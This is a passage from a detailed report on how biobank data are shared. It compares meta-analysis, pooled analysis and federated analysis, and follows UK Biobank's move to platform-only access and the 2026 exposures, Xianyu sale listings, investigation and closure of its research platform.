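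For the meta-analysis, the team ran an association study on each platform, downloaded the results and combined them. For the pooled analysis, it copied the UK Biobank data into the Researcher Workbench, merged the two datasets and ran one study, with an extra term for which cohort each person came from. These are the results for LDL cholesterol, with the costs of the whole project:

| | Meta-analysis | Pooled analysis |
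|---|---:|---:|
| Variants with a significant link | 490 | 464 |
| Significant in both analyses | 400 | 400 |
| Significant in this analysis only | 90 | 64 |
| Largest computing expense | $220 | $360 |
| Inputs and outputs of the computing steps | 32 | 19 |

The computing expenses came from preparing the All of Us data for the meta-analysis and merging the two sets of variants for the pooled analysis. The $140 difference hardly matters compared with the difference in researchers' time, since the meta-analysis took about twice as long. For the meta-analysis, the team had to repeat most steps on a second platform and keep two copies of its code consistent. It also couldn't compare the two sets of records directly, which made differences in measurement harder to notice.

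In theory, pooled analysis and meta-analysis should give equivalent results if the datasets are equivalent, but these datasets were not. Some variants also fell just short of significance in one analysis, and others dropped out during quality checks. The software requires at least six copies of a variant, so one with four copies in All of Us and five in UK Biobank would fail on both platforms but pass in the pooled data. Partly for this reason, the pooled analysis covered almost 1.5 million variants that the meta-analysis did not, most of them rare.

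Those extra variants didn't lead to more findings overall, probably because even a pooled study this size has little power to detect the effect of a variant that only a few people carry. They may matter more for some groups than others. The pooled analysis alone found six rare variants, five of them most common in people of African ancestry and one in people of Latin American ancestry. The meta-analysis alone found two rare variants. These numbers are small, but around a fifth of the variants that only one method found were most common in people of neither European nor Asian ancestry, so the choice of method may affect who benefits from the research.

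Deflaux and colleagues did not establish which list was more accurate. Both methods recovered well-known genes, and their estimates agreed closely with two earlier studies (R² of about 83% to 97%, where 100% is perfect agreement). Some agreement was expected, because one of those studies included some of the same UK Biobank participants. Meta-analysis therefore works almost as well as pooling for common variants but takes longer, and Deflaux and colleagues thought pooling might be better for rare ones.

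But pooling was already becoming harder, because UK Biobank's later sequence data could not leave its platform. A team that wanted to pool records in the Workbench had to use the older release, which left out about 60% of UK Biobank's participants. Deflaux and colleagues suggested that data holders let researchers move some records, such as blood test results, between secure platforms, or keep copies of several datasets on a platform they all trust. Either would create more copies of the data, but on access-controlled platforms.

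### Federated analysis

The third remedy is federated analysis, in which researchers send a program to each site and get back only totals. It can be an automated meta-analysis. Chunduru, Joel and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Global Federated Genome-Wide Association Meta-Analysis Using GA4GH TES*, tested such a system on 100,000 synthetic people at five simulated sites.

It can also do something closer to pooling. Take the gout model again. Let x be the list of one participant's values (genotype, age, sex and so on), y be 1 if the person has gout and 0 if not, and p be the probability that the model currently gives them. A computer fits the model by starting with a guess for the coefficients, β, and improving it in rounds:

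new β = β + I⁻¹U, where U = Σ x(y − p) and I = Σ p(1 − p)xxᵀ

U gives the direction in which to change the coefficients, and I helps set the size of the change. Both are sums over participants, so each site can add up its own part and send only the totals. A coordinator adds the totals, updates β and sends it back to the sites for another round. The answer is the same as if all the records had been in one file, because the site totals add up to the same sums.

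*DataSHIELD* (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes widely used software that works like this. Its users include the EU Child Cohort Network, which has 37 cohorts and more than 300,000 children, according to *Early-life infections and life course health and disease* (Karachaliou, Kogevinas and colleagues, 2026). DataSHIELD checks outputs automatically. By default it blocks any table with a cell covering fewer than three people, and it does not fit models with too many coefficients for the number of participants. It also withholds each participant's predicted value and the error in that prediction, which statisticians often plot to see whether a model fits badly for some people.

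Saciuk, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression*, tested how closely federated results match those from combined data. They split the records of 7,272 Israeli patients with depression into two regions and looked for predictors of treatment failure. The federated and centralized analyses each selected 24 predictors, of which 23 were the same, and the coefficients were almost identical. But the team could not calculate the model's sensitivity, the share of treatment failures it correctly predicted, without individual records, so they used the combined dataset for that. The test was also easy because both halves of the data came from a single health insurer that recorded everything in the same way.

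Totals can reveal something about individuals, especially at a small site, so some systems encrypt them. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read, but in April 2022 Goldacre and Morley found no substantial working use of it in health. Cho, Froelicher and colleagues (2025) combined it with a method that splits secret numbers between several computers to run association studies on five datasets, including one with 410,000 UK Biobank participants. *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* reports that a study of about that size, with 90 million variants, took less than five hours. *Safeguarding biomedical AI* reports that the method also worked for a study of an eye disease across three collections with 111,807 people, although the sites first had to agree on how to define the disease.

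Getting permission is now a bigger obstacle than computing power, because a closed platform has to release the totals in every round. If a person takes three days to check each release, the reviews add 18 days to a model that needs six rounds. Reviewers can't check totals that are encrypted.

### A federated network in Britain and Singapore

In 2022 a team led by Serena Nik-Zainal of the University of Cambridge connected Genomics England's platform to one at a Cambridge research centre. She called it the UK's first known demonstration of federation with genomic data. According to DARE UK's *Sprint Exemplar Projects*, the team ran a joint analysis on both platforms and combined the results in a separate secure cloud.

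A more general system is now in use. *Five safes task execution service* (Beck, Lockhart-Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets trusted research environments accept outside programs without changing their rules. A researcher submits a program to a service outside the environments. Each environment regularly checks the service for new requests, so nobody outside needs access to it. The environment confirms that the project, the researcher and the tools have approval, then runs the program without an internet connection. A person reviews the output before the researcher receives it.

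Dementias Platform UK, which gives researchers access to many dementia studies, uses the software to run analyses across several environments. Another deployment connects two environments in Singapore to services in Nottingham, so a British researcher can send the same program to both environments while the patient records stay in Singapore.

The system can run almost any program that an environment approves. In tests with up to 100,000 synthetic patients, simple tables and summary statistics took 21 to 51 seconds from start to finish. These tests left out the human review, which takes far longer than the computing. Software could speed up the review, but most environments still require a person to sign off. Beck and colleagues have not yet systematically studied how someone might attack the system.

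A team can use the network to count patients or compare averages across sites, but the software doesn't support federated learning, in which several sites train one AI model by repeatedly exchanging its weights. Beck and colleagues explain that reviewers have no generally accepted way to check weights for information about individual patients, the same problem that keeps trained models inside All of Us.

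Britain now has to decide how far to rely on such connections. The government and Wellcome are setting up a £600 million Health Data Research Service as a single point of access to NHS data in England. eScience Lab's *Federation First* (2025) argues that the service should link existing environments instead of copying their data into a new central store. This would avoid another large copy, but researchers would still have to handle differences between the platforms. The PHG Foundation's *The federation of trusted research environments for genomics and health* (2024) warns that even when platforms let results out, the formats may differ, making the results slow and expensive to combine.

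## UK Biobank ends routine downloads, 2024 to early 2026

In May 2024 UK Biobank, which had never let researchers download whole genomes, decided to end downloads of the rest of its data, including health records, survey answers and scans. New projects would work only on the UKB-RAP, and existing projects would get no more downloads. UK Biobank called the policy "Platform-by-default" because it allowed some exceptions. According to UK Biobank's *Report and Financial Statements 30 September 2024* (2024), the board made the decision with strong support from Wellcome and the Medical Research Council.

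### From the decision to new file permissions

On 12 June Borfitz published an interview in which Mark Effingham, UK Biobank's deputy chief executive, said it would "soon be a platform-only model". UK Biobank formally announced the change on 5 July, telling researchers that about a third of active projects already used only the platform. Researchers on the other projects could keep the files they had until their projects ended, and then had to delete them. UK Biobank also froze the dataset until the last quarter of 2024, so that every team would have the same version during the move.

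Under UK Biobank's guidance, teams could not reuse their old files for other projects. A laboratory that started a second project had to use the platform for it, even if a colleague already had the same data on disk.

In an open letter the following April, medConfidential (2025) asked why UK Biobank's leaders had warned users before restricting downloads. A warning gives users time to download a last copy. But researchers with grants and deadlines also needed time to plan, and many thought the notice far too short.

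The restriction works through file permissions. Researchers can open and analyse a file marked as non-downloadable on the platform's machines, but the software stops them from transferring it to an outside computer. For new workspaces, UK Biobank only had to change the system that sets permissions when the platform delivers the data. Thousands of older workspaces already held unmarked files, so DNAnexus had to develop a way to mark them. It finished in August 2024. Until then, teams could presumably still download some files from older workspaces.

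The mark applied only to files that UK Biobank supplied. If the gout team opened the marked table of diagnoses in a notebook and saved a new file, the team could download that file without a prior check, even if it held a row for every participant.

Researchers could copy data out of the platform, although UK Biobank told participants it was like a reference library where researchers "can't remove or copy any of the books".

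At least some users knew this. In its letter, medConfidential supported the end of downloads but quoted an earlier letter in which users told UK Biobank that "a nefarious user could trivially export data from RAP in several different ways". According to those users, UK Biobank's access team had confirmed this. The account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the UK Biobank Oversight Committee's later description of the 2024 restriction as a block "reinforced by policy, but not an airlock". If the account is right, UK Biobank knew of the weakness at least a year before the listings of April 2026.

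### UK Biobank's reasons

In its announcement, UK Biobank gave two main reasons for ending routine downloads. The growing size and complexity of the data made it hard to keep tens of thousands of users up to date, and UK Biobank wanted more secure control over who could access participants' data and where it was stored. It made the change in 2024 because it thought the platform could by then support most types of analysis.

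The size of the data explains the restriction on genomes and scans better than it explains the restriction on health records. The health record tables were still small enough to download in minutes, so security was the stronger reason for keeping them on the platform.

Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, gave a third reason to The Transmitter (2024), a neuroscience news site. UK Biobank wanted participants' records from their family doctors (general practitioners, or GPs), and Collins thought it was more likely to get them if all the data stayed on the platform.

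The change also reduced accidental leaks through GitHub, because researchers who use the records only on the platform have no local copies to upload with their code by mistake. So even without an output check, the policy protected the data fairly well from careless researchers, but it did much less to stop those who wanted to take it.

### Objections from laboratories with heavy computing

Laboratories that study brain scans or do large genetic computations objected within hours of the announcement. They could run extra analyses on university clusters almost for free, but on the platform they would have to pay for every hour of computing while the university's machines stood idle. Timothy Raben, a statistical geneticist at Michigan State University, calculated that moving all his analyses to the platform would double his annual research expenses.

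Elvisha Dhamala of the Feinstein Institutes for Medical Research pointed out that imaging researchers often adjust an analysis and run it again several times. Suppose a program needs one hour on a 16-processor machine for each of 100,000 brain scans. These are the costs at the current prices in UK Biobank's calculator:

| Work | Spot machines | On-demand machines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Test on 1,000 scans | £134 | £502 |
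| One run on all 100,000 scans | £13,440 | £50,240 |
| Five runs on all 100,000 scans | £67,200 | £251,200 |

A careful laboratory would test its changes on the small sample and run the full set only once or twice. Even so, the bill could easily exceed its computing budget, especially if the laboratory had written its grant application when downloads were still available.

Ye Ella Tian, a brain imaging researcher, complained that groups had already paid more than £10,000 for access, and called the decision "totally profit-driven". The accusation about profit is weak, because UK Biobank is a charity and says in *Financial support and credit programmes* that it charges researchers only to cover the cost of handling their applications. But the complaint about paying twice was fair, since some groups had bought access expecting to use computers they already had.

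The platform also lacked some software. UK Biobank accepted that the platform could not yet handle some types of image analysis. Stephanie Noble of Northeastern University had spent a month designing an analysis and planning its budget but had not yet downloaded any data. She had to stop and wait for training on the platform.

Franco Pestilli of the University of Texas at Austin thought that researchers studying topics such as lifestyle and ageing might manage well on the platform. He was more worried that if other large datasets followed, universities might lose their computing centres, and with them the staff who know how to store and analyse such data. UK Biobank's decision was unlikely to have that effect on its own, but All of Us and Genomics England already required researchers to work on their platforms.

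### Credits, training and new tools

Wellcome gave another £10 million to improve the platform, help researchers move to it and prepare for a new contract to run it. Part of Wellcome's funding paid for computing credits. Any project that did not qualify for other help could receive £1,000, and UK Biobank would consider larger awards case by case. Under the terms UK Biobank (2024) published in December, researchers had to use the credits within six months. They could spend them on computing and storage but not access fees, and could not transfer them to another project.

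This was enough for most users, if UK Biobank is right that around 90% of projects cost less than £1,000, but it did little to help the laboratories that had complained most. At spot prices, £1,000 buys about 7,400 hours on a 16-processor machine, which is 7% of the time needed to process the 100,000 scans once.

Researchers had to complete training before they could use the data on the platform, including a Medical Research Council course on confidentiality and instruction in how to work there. UK Biobank also added imaging tools, including MONAI, free software that uses AI to help researchers label and analyse scans, according to its *Report and Financial Statements* (2025).

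### Who could still download

Researchers who couldn't work on the platform could apply to the Access Committee for an exemption. Collins said that they would need "a compelling case". The committee met quarterly, so an application could take months. UK Biobank's policy set out what it would consider:

| Reason for the request | Would the committee consider it? |
|---|---|
| The platform lacks the necessary software | Yes |
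| The platform lacks computing power, such as graphics processors | Yes |
| Moving to the platform would cost a lot, roughly £50,000 | Yes |
| The team does not have enough money | No |
| The team wants to combine the data with outside data that the law prevents it from moving to the platform | No |

Applicants had to ask for as little data as possible, show they could keep it secure, and plan how to put the finished analysis on the platform. UK Biobank rejected anyone who was behind on annual reports or had otherwise broken its rules. Teams that received linked health records had to keep them in the UK or the European Economic Area. Exemptions lasted until the end of 2026 or the end of the project, whichever came first, and never covered exomes or whole genomes.

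Under the £50,000 guideline, a laboratory facing a £20,000 bill would probably not get an exemption because of cost, but the standard credit would cover only £1,000. The laboratory would have to persuade UK Biobank to award more credits, find the money elsewhere or do a smaller study.

The rule in the last row of the table caused trouble for researchers who combine cohorts. If the gout team wanted to analyse UK Biobank's records together with those of a hospital that could not legally release its own, UK Biobank would not send the hospital a copy, though the team could still combine summary results. In 2025 UK Biobank began to develop another option, which would place its data in other organisations' secure environments if their controls matched those of the UKB-RAP. Members of a group of drug companies were the first to try it. UK Biobank was also working to put the data on some of the most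 powerful supercomputers in the UK and Europe. That would help with heavy computing, but researchers still could not use the ordinary university clusters they had complained about leaving idle.

medConfidential objected that UK Biobank had not told participants which projects held exemptions. Participants could read a summary of each approved project on UK Biobank's website, so a note beside each exempted project would have told them whether a copy of their data had left the platform. By May 2026 UK Biobank had stopped taking new requests, according to UK Biobank's *Applying for a data access exemption*.

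### Research use after the change

UK Biobank's accounts do not suggest that research as a whole collapsed. Each column gives the figures in the report for the year ending on 30 September:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Active researchers | over 19,400 | over 22,000 |
| Projects under way | over 3,700 | around 3,800 |
| Peer-reviewed papers, cumulative | 13,192 | over 18,000 |

The number of active users on the platform doubled in the year to September 2025. By then 15,000 researchers had completed the training, and about 3,000 used the platform each month. They ran more than 8 million hours of computing a month, an average of about 2,700 hours each, so at least some of them were doing heavy computing.

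These figures are weak evidence of the policy's effect. Use of the platform had to rise once UK Biobank closed the main alternative. Papers often appear years after a team gets its data, so many 2025 papers must have come from earlier downloads. Use was also growing before the change, and the number of projects barely rose after it. UK Biobank reported that applications from lower-income countries had more than tripled in a year, but it credited this to a fund, launched in April 2024, that pays their application costs.

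The totals also combine all kinds of research, so enough new users studying health records or proteins could hide a fall in brain imaging, where researchers expected the most harm. A better test would compare the number of new imaging projects before and after July 2024 and count the teams that gave up or used a smaller sample because of cost. UK Biobank's totals don't show this, so there is little evidence yet for either the researchers' warnings or UK Biobank's optimism.

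### The copies left outside

The new policy did not recall the copies that UK Biobank had already sent out. Its Oversight Committee counted some of them by project and others by institution:

| Unit | Approximate number | What the number covers |
|---|---:|---|
| Projects | 3,000 | Still running with downloaded data in mid-2024 |
| Projects | 1,200 | Still running with downloaded data in April 2026 |
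| Institutions | 1,500 | Allowed to download data before the policy changed |
| Institutions | 700 | Contract expired, deletion not confirmed |
| Institutions | 200 | Holding an exemption from the new policy |

The counts of projects and institutions can't be added or subtracted, because a project may involve several institutions, each with its own contract, and a large university may take part in dozens of projects. The 700 institutions are probably among the 1,500, which would mean that nearly half of those allowed to download had a confirmation overdue, but the committee does not say how the groups overlap. It also does not count the copies of the data, and one team may have several, including backups.

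The number of running projects with downloads fell by about 1,800 in less than two years because their contracts ended. UK Biobank expected the last to finish by April 2027, three years after it stopped approving projects under the old model. But a project can end without proof that the team has deleted its files, as with the 700 missing confirmations. UK Biobank's *Project Management FAQs* describes a three-month grace period for teams to upload what they need to the platform. Lead scientists must then confirm that they have deleted the data from their own systems.

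The committee also listed, without giving a number, institutions that may have taken participant-level data off the platform despite the ban. UK Biobank could not count them from its contracts because nobody had approved those copies.

### GP records and the plan for an output check

UK Biobank already had hospital, cancer and death records for its participants. Many people with depression, diabetes or dementia mainly see their GP, so hospital records miss a large share of cases. UK Biobank expected GP records to roughly double the number of recorded cases of some conditions. It could get the GP records centrally in Scotland and Wales, but in England thousands of practices controlled them, and very few agreed to release them.

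In October 2024 the health secretary, Wes Streeting, announced that NHS England would take over responsibility for sharing these records with studies whose participants had consented. Collins had hoped that moving to the platform would help UK Biobank get the records, but the move alone did not satisfy the NHS. In 2025 UK Biobank, NHS England and the government agreed that researchers would not get GP records through the UKB-RAP until it had output checks. This condition was consistent with the government's 2022 policy on secure data environments.

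UK Biobank planned an automated system to check the files that researchers wanted to take out. Our Future Health and FinnGen have people check files, but UK Biobank estimated that this would require more than 80 full-time staff, when its whole workforce was a little over 315. It also expected an automated system to be more consistent than human reviewers. An airlock would hold each file while AI software decided whether it contained participant-level data, which would reduce the number of files that a person had to read.

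Wellcome provided money for the system in late 2024, but UK Biobank did not open the tender to suppliers until February 2026. Consultants drew up an outline between March and May 2025, and a group that included experts from Genomics England, All of Us and Our Future Health advised on the details until January 2026. UK Biobank planned to have the airlock working by November 2026 and the AI software by June 2027.

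That same month the government approved the release of GP records to UK Biobank. Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026) reported that researchers would have to wait until the Department of Health and Social Care had approved the platform's security.

The condition did not protect the hospital records already on the platform. UK Biobank (2025) acknowledged in its procurement plan that it would also need output checks to get the certification that would let it keep offering linked health records. While it prepared the tender, researchers could still use those records and export files made from them. UK Biobank had not yet chosen a supplier when participant records appeared for sale in April 2026. A full manual check would have been expensive and slow, but UK Biobank could have limited how many files researchers took out and had a small team read those.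 It adopted this approach only after the listings, according to UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP*.

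## Participant records leave the platform, March and April 2026

In spring 2026, UK Biobank's records got out through old downloads and unchecked exports from its platform. The Guardian reported in March that researchers had accidentally put participant data online with their code. In April, sellers in China advertised records that people had apparently exported from the platform.

### Records in public code repositories

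Researchers can easily upload participant data to GitHub by accident. The gout team might keep its program in the same folder as the table of participants that the program reads. If a journal asks for the code and someone uploads the whole folder, the table goes online too.

According to *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (2026), UK Biobank first found participant data in a public repository in 2022. The researcher involved removed the data, and UK Biobank reminded all other researchers of their contract. It found more cases as journals asked more researchers for their code. It then made training in data security compulsory, built a tool that researchers must use to check code before publishing it, and began to search repositories every day.

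On 14 March 2026 The Guardian reported dozens of exposures of UK Biobank data. One file had millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026). In a BMJ editorial on the findings, *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, Luc Rocher of the University of Oxford and Jessica Morley, a co-author of the Goldacre review, wrote that UK Biobank had sent at least 80 legal takedown notices.

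UK Biobank seems to send these notices only when it can't identify or reach the people who posted the files. In a post on the technology forum Hacker News, *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, Rocher added that UK Biobank had probably never given these people access. If so, some files had reached people without approved access before they appeared online, and careless uploads by approved researchers explain only part of the problem. About a quarter of the files in the notices contained genetic data.

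Other counts are higher. Rocher later spoke of hundreds of public leaks in a year, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*. medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* gives a figure of more than 500, which the group says UK Biobank has admitted. These numbers may not conflict, because one notice can list several files and many researchers presumably remove a file when UK Biobank asks.

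### The re-identification test

The Guardian also tested whether a reporter could find one person in the data. A volunteer gave the reporter her month and year of birth and details of a major operation. The reporter used those two facts to find the volunteer's hospital diagnoses.

A month and year of birth and the approximate date of one operation were enough to identify someone because few participants share both. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, so a file on 400,000 of them has about 1,100 people for each month and year of birth (400,000 / 360). If one person in 10,000 had the same operation at about the same time, the chance that anyone else among the 1,100 did is only about 10%, so a single match is probably the right person.

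Collins replied that the participant had chosen to share her details and that this was "not a failure of our approach to data confidentiality". He argued that an attacker would need specific matching information from another source to identify someone. He added that the participant intended to stay in the study.

Because she cooperated, the test did not identify an unwilling participant. But she contributed only two facts, which her relatives, friends and colleagues might well know. medConfidential's *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026) explains that one known event is enough because the same code links all of a participant's records, so anyone who finds one of them can read the rest.

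The test involved only one person, who was known to be a participant. An attacker who did not know whether a neighbour had joined the study would have weaker evidence that a matching record was the neighbour's. UK Biobank recruited fewer than one in a hundred people in the UK, so the record could easily belong to a stranger with a similar history. Each further fact the attacker knew about the neighbour would reduce that doubt.

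The result also matters legally. Rocher and Morley cite guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO regards data as personal if someone could re-identify the people in it using public resources and ordinary investigative methods, so removing names doesn't by itself exempt data from data protection law.

### The listings on Xianyu

On 14 April an unnamed researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its participants' data on Xianyu, Alibaba's online marketplace for sales between consumers. Over the next three days, UK Biobank's staff looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers.

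Most of these sellers offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that were already public. Some also mentioned FinnGen, All of Us or the China Kadoorie Biobank, a large Chinese health study. UK Biobank warned all three, but its Oversight Committee does not report that anyone was selling participant-level data from those three. A company working for UK Biobank later obtained five datasets connected with the listings, four of which were summary statistics that anyone could have downloaded free from American or European websites.

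Three listings appeared to offer participant-level data. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government and data, told the House of Commons on 23 April that at least one of the datasets seemed to cover all 500,000 participants (Hansard, 2026). UK Biobank could not be sure exactly what the files contained. Murray said that UK Biobank's datasets could include month and year of birth, lifestyle, blood measurements, mental health and diagnoses, but not names or addresses.

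By 17 April UK Biobank had written to three Chinese institutions and to Alibaba, and on 20 April it asked the British government for help. The listings it had reported seemed to be gone by the next morning. Alibaba also removed a few new ones that appeared, and set up keyword searches to catch any more. Murray told MPs that Alibaba did not believe anyone had bought the data. In a second letter to participants, also called *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, Collins apologised and repeated that there had been no sales.

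That assurance is limited because Xianyu carries only the advertisements. Sellers deliver any files by other means, so a seller can still have the data after Alibaba removes the listing. Alibaba may also not know about private deals. The company working for UK Biobank obtained real participant records from one of the three, so at least one seller was able to deliver.

### Tracing the records to approved projects

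Participant codes differ between projects, so even a screenshot with a few codes can show which project received the data. UK Biobank traced the three listings this way and then asked the institutions what had happened.

| Listing | Project to which UK Biobank traced it | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Records of all 500,000 participants, including diagnoses | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's account, exported the data and offered them for sale |
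| Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of participant codes | Screenshot: Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, working with China-Japan Union Hospital. Dataset: Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | None that accounts for both |
| Unspecified data, which turned out to include some health outcomes | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee who was not registered on the project used a registered researcher's account, exported the data and offered them for sale |

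In the second case, the codes in the screenshot belonged to the Beijing hospital's project. Its lead scientist contacted the seller, examined the dataset and reported that it was not the one the project had received. UK Biobank found that it had supplied this dataset to the Shanghai hospital's project. By June nobody had explained how one project's codes ended up in an advertisement for another project's data. UK Biobank had banned the Beijing hospital and its partner but said it might reconsider after its investigation.

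Ministers had given a simpler account in April. Murray told MPs that the three institutions had probably downloaded the datasets themselves. He objected to the word "leak" and called the event "a legitimate download of legitimate data by a legitimately accredited organisation". Two hospitals later blamed people who had no right to use the platform. Even a registered researcher would have broken the contract by exporting the records. On 28 April the science minister, Lord Vallance, named Second Xiangya, China-Japan Union and Beijing Chao-Yang as responsible, according to Hansard's *UK Biobank Data* (2026). He did not mention Tongji or the Shanghai hospital, whose roles the committee described in June.

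Even the committee's version relies heavily on what the hospitals and their lead scientists told UK Biobank, which had little opportunity to check it. A hospital might rather blame a student or a temporary worker than a senior researcher. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone altered the data and exported them from the platform. But Second Xiangya's project had also downloaded data in earlier years, so its records could have come from that copy instead. The committee does not know why the sellers did it or who stood to benefit.

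The investigation grew further on 25 April, when a second anonymous informant accused a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis of using UK Biobank records without permission. UK Biobank could not firmly link the informant's sample to a project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's teaching materials to a project at Soochow University.

All of these institutions are in China, but Murray told MPs that UK Biobank had previously suspended Yale University for misusing data.

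### Four weaknesses

If the hospitals' statements are right, the platform let in the wrong people because it could check which account was logging in but not who was using it. A second login step helps against a stranger with a stolen password, but much less against someone whose colleague helps them log in. The committee does not say whether the two account holders knew what was happening. Louise Thomas, who studies medical imaging at the University of Westminster, was shocked and asked whether anyone still casually shares login details, according to the Science Media Centre.

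Software alone can't solve this problem, because a log records which account exported a file, but only the hospital can find out who was using the account. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that institutions should therefore be accountable for what happens to data after they get access, and that secure platforms and audit logs are not enough without that accountability.

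The second weakness was that nobody checked outgoing files. Murray called this a "loophole" that UK Biobank had identified immediately, but the charity had known about it before the listings and was already buying a system to check exports.

Monitoring did not compensate for this, since DNAnexus sent alerts only after a download. UK Biobank also paid a company to watch the internet for its data, but none of its monitoring detected the listings. The independent risk expert whom the committee appointed concluded that without the anonymous email, UK Biobank might never have known about the sale. UK Biobank has since obtained logs that go back to mid-2024. It was still reviewing them in June and warned that they might be incomplete, so it could not yet say how many other people had exported participant records.

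UK Biobank learned of these sellers because they advertised. A person who passes a file privately to a friend leaves nothing on a public website, so the known cases are probably a poor guide to the total.

The remaining weakness was the older copies outside the platform, which about 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting. These copies contributed more to the March exposures than to the April listings. Vallance told the Lords that exposures on GitHub would no longer be possible "because of the inability to download", according to Hansard. That can be true only of new data, because a researcher with an old copy can still upload it. Blocking downloads also would not help with files already online, and Rocher pointed out that it is too late to audit their deletion.

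At first some observers thought the April records had also come from copies UK Biobank had sent out. The PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean*, last updated on 28 April, attributes both episodes to the loss of control once data leave a secure setting. If the committee is right that the April records came from the platform, the sale could have happened even if UK Biobank had recovered every old download.

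### The dispute over harm

UK Biobank judged that it had contained the incident quickly. It pointed out that the files did not name anyone, that nobody had confirmed a sale and that re-identification was unlikely. It also accepted that participants were worried and might lose trust. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's Access Committee, went further, saying that swift action had "prevented any data from being sold". The evidence doesn't support that much confidence, because investigators could not rule out private sales.

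Rocher was far more alarmed and described "a grim picture for participants and for the NHS". Rocher said that UK Biobank had assured participants from 2006 to 2021 that it would share only anonymised data, and that the Guardian's test showed this assurance did not hold. The National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, said on the day of the announcement that she was "profoundly concerned".

medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) argues that de-identification only makes it hard to find someone you don't know. The ICO is investigating whether someone outside UK Biobank committed a crime under section 170 of the Data Protection Act, which covers obtaining or disclosing personal data without permission. medConfidential argues that there would be little to investigate if the records were not personal data. This is reasonable, but opening an inquiry does not settle whether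 they are personal data.

Much of this disagreement is about who might try to identify participants. A stranger with only the file would struggle to name anyone in it, but a former colleague or an ex-partner might be able to. The April tables may well have included month and year of birth as well as diagnoses, the same kinds of facts as in the Guardian's test. Murray refused to give MPs a complete assurance that nobody could identify a participant. He thought it would take very advanced methods, though the Guardian's reporter had needed only two facts.

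The critics are therefore right that the risk is real, but they have not shown that anyone has used the files to harm a participant. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because someone who secretly looks up a colleague's diagnoses is unlikely to report it. UK Biobank is right that the listings were contained, but it can't know whether the files were.

medConfidential also criticised the investigation. Two committee members interviewed seven executives and two participants in a single day and spoke to no other staff. UK Biobank's own chief lawyer acted as the committee's secretary. The committee discussed code repositories as a risk, but it did not count the earlier exposures or examine what had happened at Yale. These are good reasons not to treat its report as an independent audit. Still, the committee did publish findings that embarrassed UK Biobank, including the failure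 of its monitoring.

### How participants responded

UK Biobank posted a statement on its website on 23 April, then sent emails or letters to the roughly 425,000 participants it could still contact. The last letters went out on 7 May. By 22 May, 276 people had asked to withdraw, about one in 1,500 of those contacted:

| Stage on 22 May | Participants |
|---|---:|
| Confirmed their withdrawal | 158 |
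| Undecided, or had not yet replied | 109 |
| Decided to stay after receiving more information | 9 |
| All requests | 276 |

Most of those who confirmed chose full withdrawal, which ends all further use of their data, rather than asking UK Biobank only to stop contacting them. Earlier press reports about Chinese researchers' use of the data had led to 166 confirmed withdrawals, and reports about insurance companies had led to 31. The April incident had caused about as many withdrawals as the reports about China, and more than a hundred requests were still open.

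These numbers suggest that few participants lost enough trust to leave, but they don't measure how many were worried. Withdrawing cannot bring back a record that someone has already exported. Some people may also stay because they value the research, as the woman in the Guardian's test did. According to UK Biobank, timing affected people's reactions more than anything else. Those who heard the news from the media before UK Biobank contacted them were the most upset.

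### What an output check would have changed

UK Biobank's committee wrote that once an output check is in place, an incident like this "should no longer be possible". That is probably right for a large table with one row per participant, which a reviewer at Our Future Health or FinnGen would be expected to notice. It is less certain for a small extract or a trained AI model, and reviewers make mistakes. The check would also affect the four weaknesses differently:

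| Weakness | Would other closed platforms have it? | What an output check would do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared accounts | Yes, any platform with remote users | It would not stop the login, but it could stop the file |
| Unchecked outgoing files | Only if nobody reviews exports | It would remove most of the weakness |
| Monitoring after the event | Yes, to some degree | It would catch bad exports before release, but not someone reading or photographing the screen |
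| Older copies outside | Only if the biobank once allowed downloads | Nothing |

The April case is therefore strong evidence against relying on users' promises to control exports, but much weaker evidence against closed platforms that review every file. It also doesn't prove that those platforms are safe, since their data might leak without anyone advertising it.

The platform had one clear advantage over downloads, which was that UK Biobank could shut out every user, as it did on the morning of 23 April. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), it was still waiting for official approval to reopen in mid-November. UK Biobank had no such control over the copies on university computers. But for someone who already had access, taking the health records from the platform seems to have been only a little harder than taking them from a university's own disk.

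## Closure, output checks and a phased reopening, April to December 2026

UK Biobank began shutting down the UKB-RAP at 10:45 am on 23 April, because it expected a minister to tell the House of Commons about the listings half an hour later. The shutdown ended every analysis running on the platform. At 12:15 pm UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers a text it had agreed with two government departments. Its Oversight Committee describes the closure as the government's request in one passage and as UK Biobank's own suggestion in another, so it is unclear who first proposed it.

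Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reports that Collins presented the closure as a temporary pause to allow a full investigation. According to the email to researchers, the platform would stay closed until UK Biobank had a technical restriction on downloads, and they could expect it back "in the first part of May".

The May date was never very plausible, and the committee later called it unrealistic. Before the listings, UK Biobank had planned to have an airlock working by November 2026, and it had not yet chosen a supplier. In *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*, Collins told researchers that the platform would stay closed while UK Biobank reviewed and strengthened its access controls, and promised a more specific timetable in early June.

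### Effects on research

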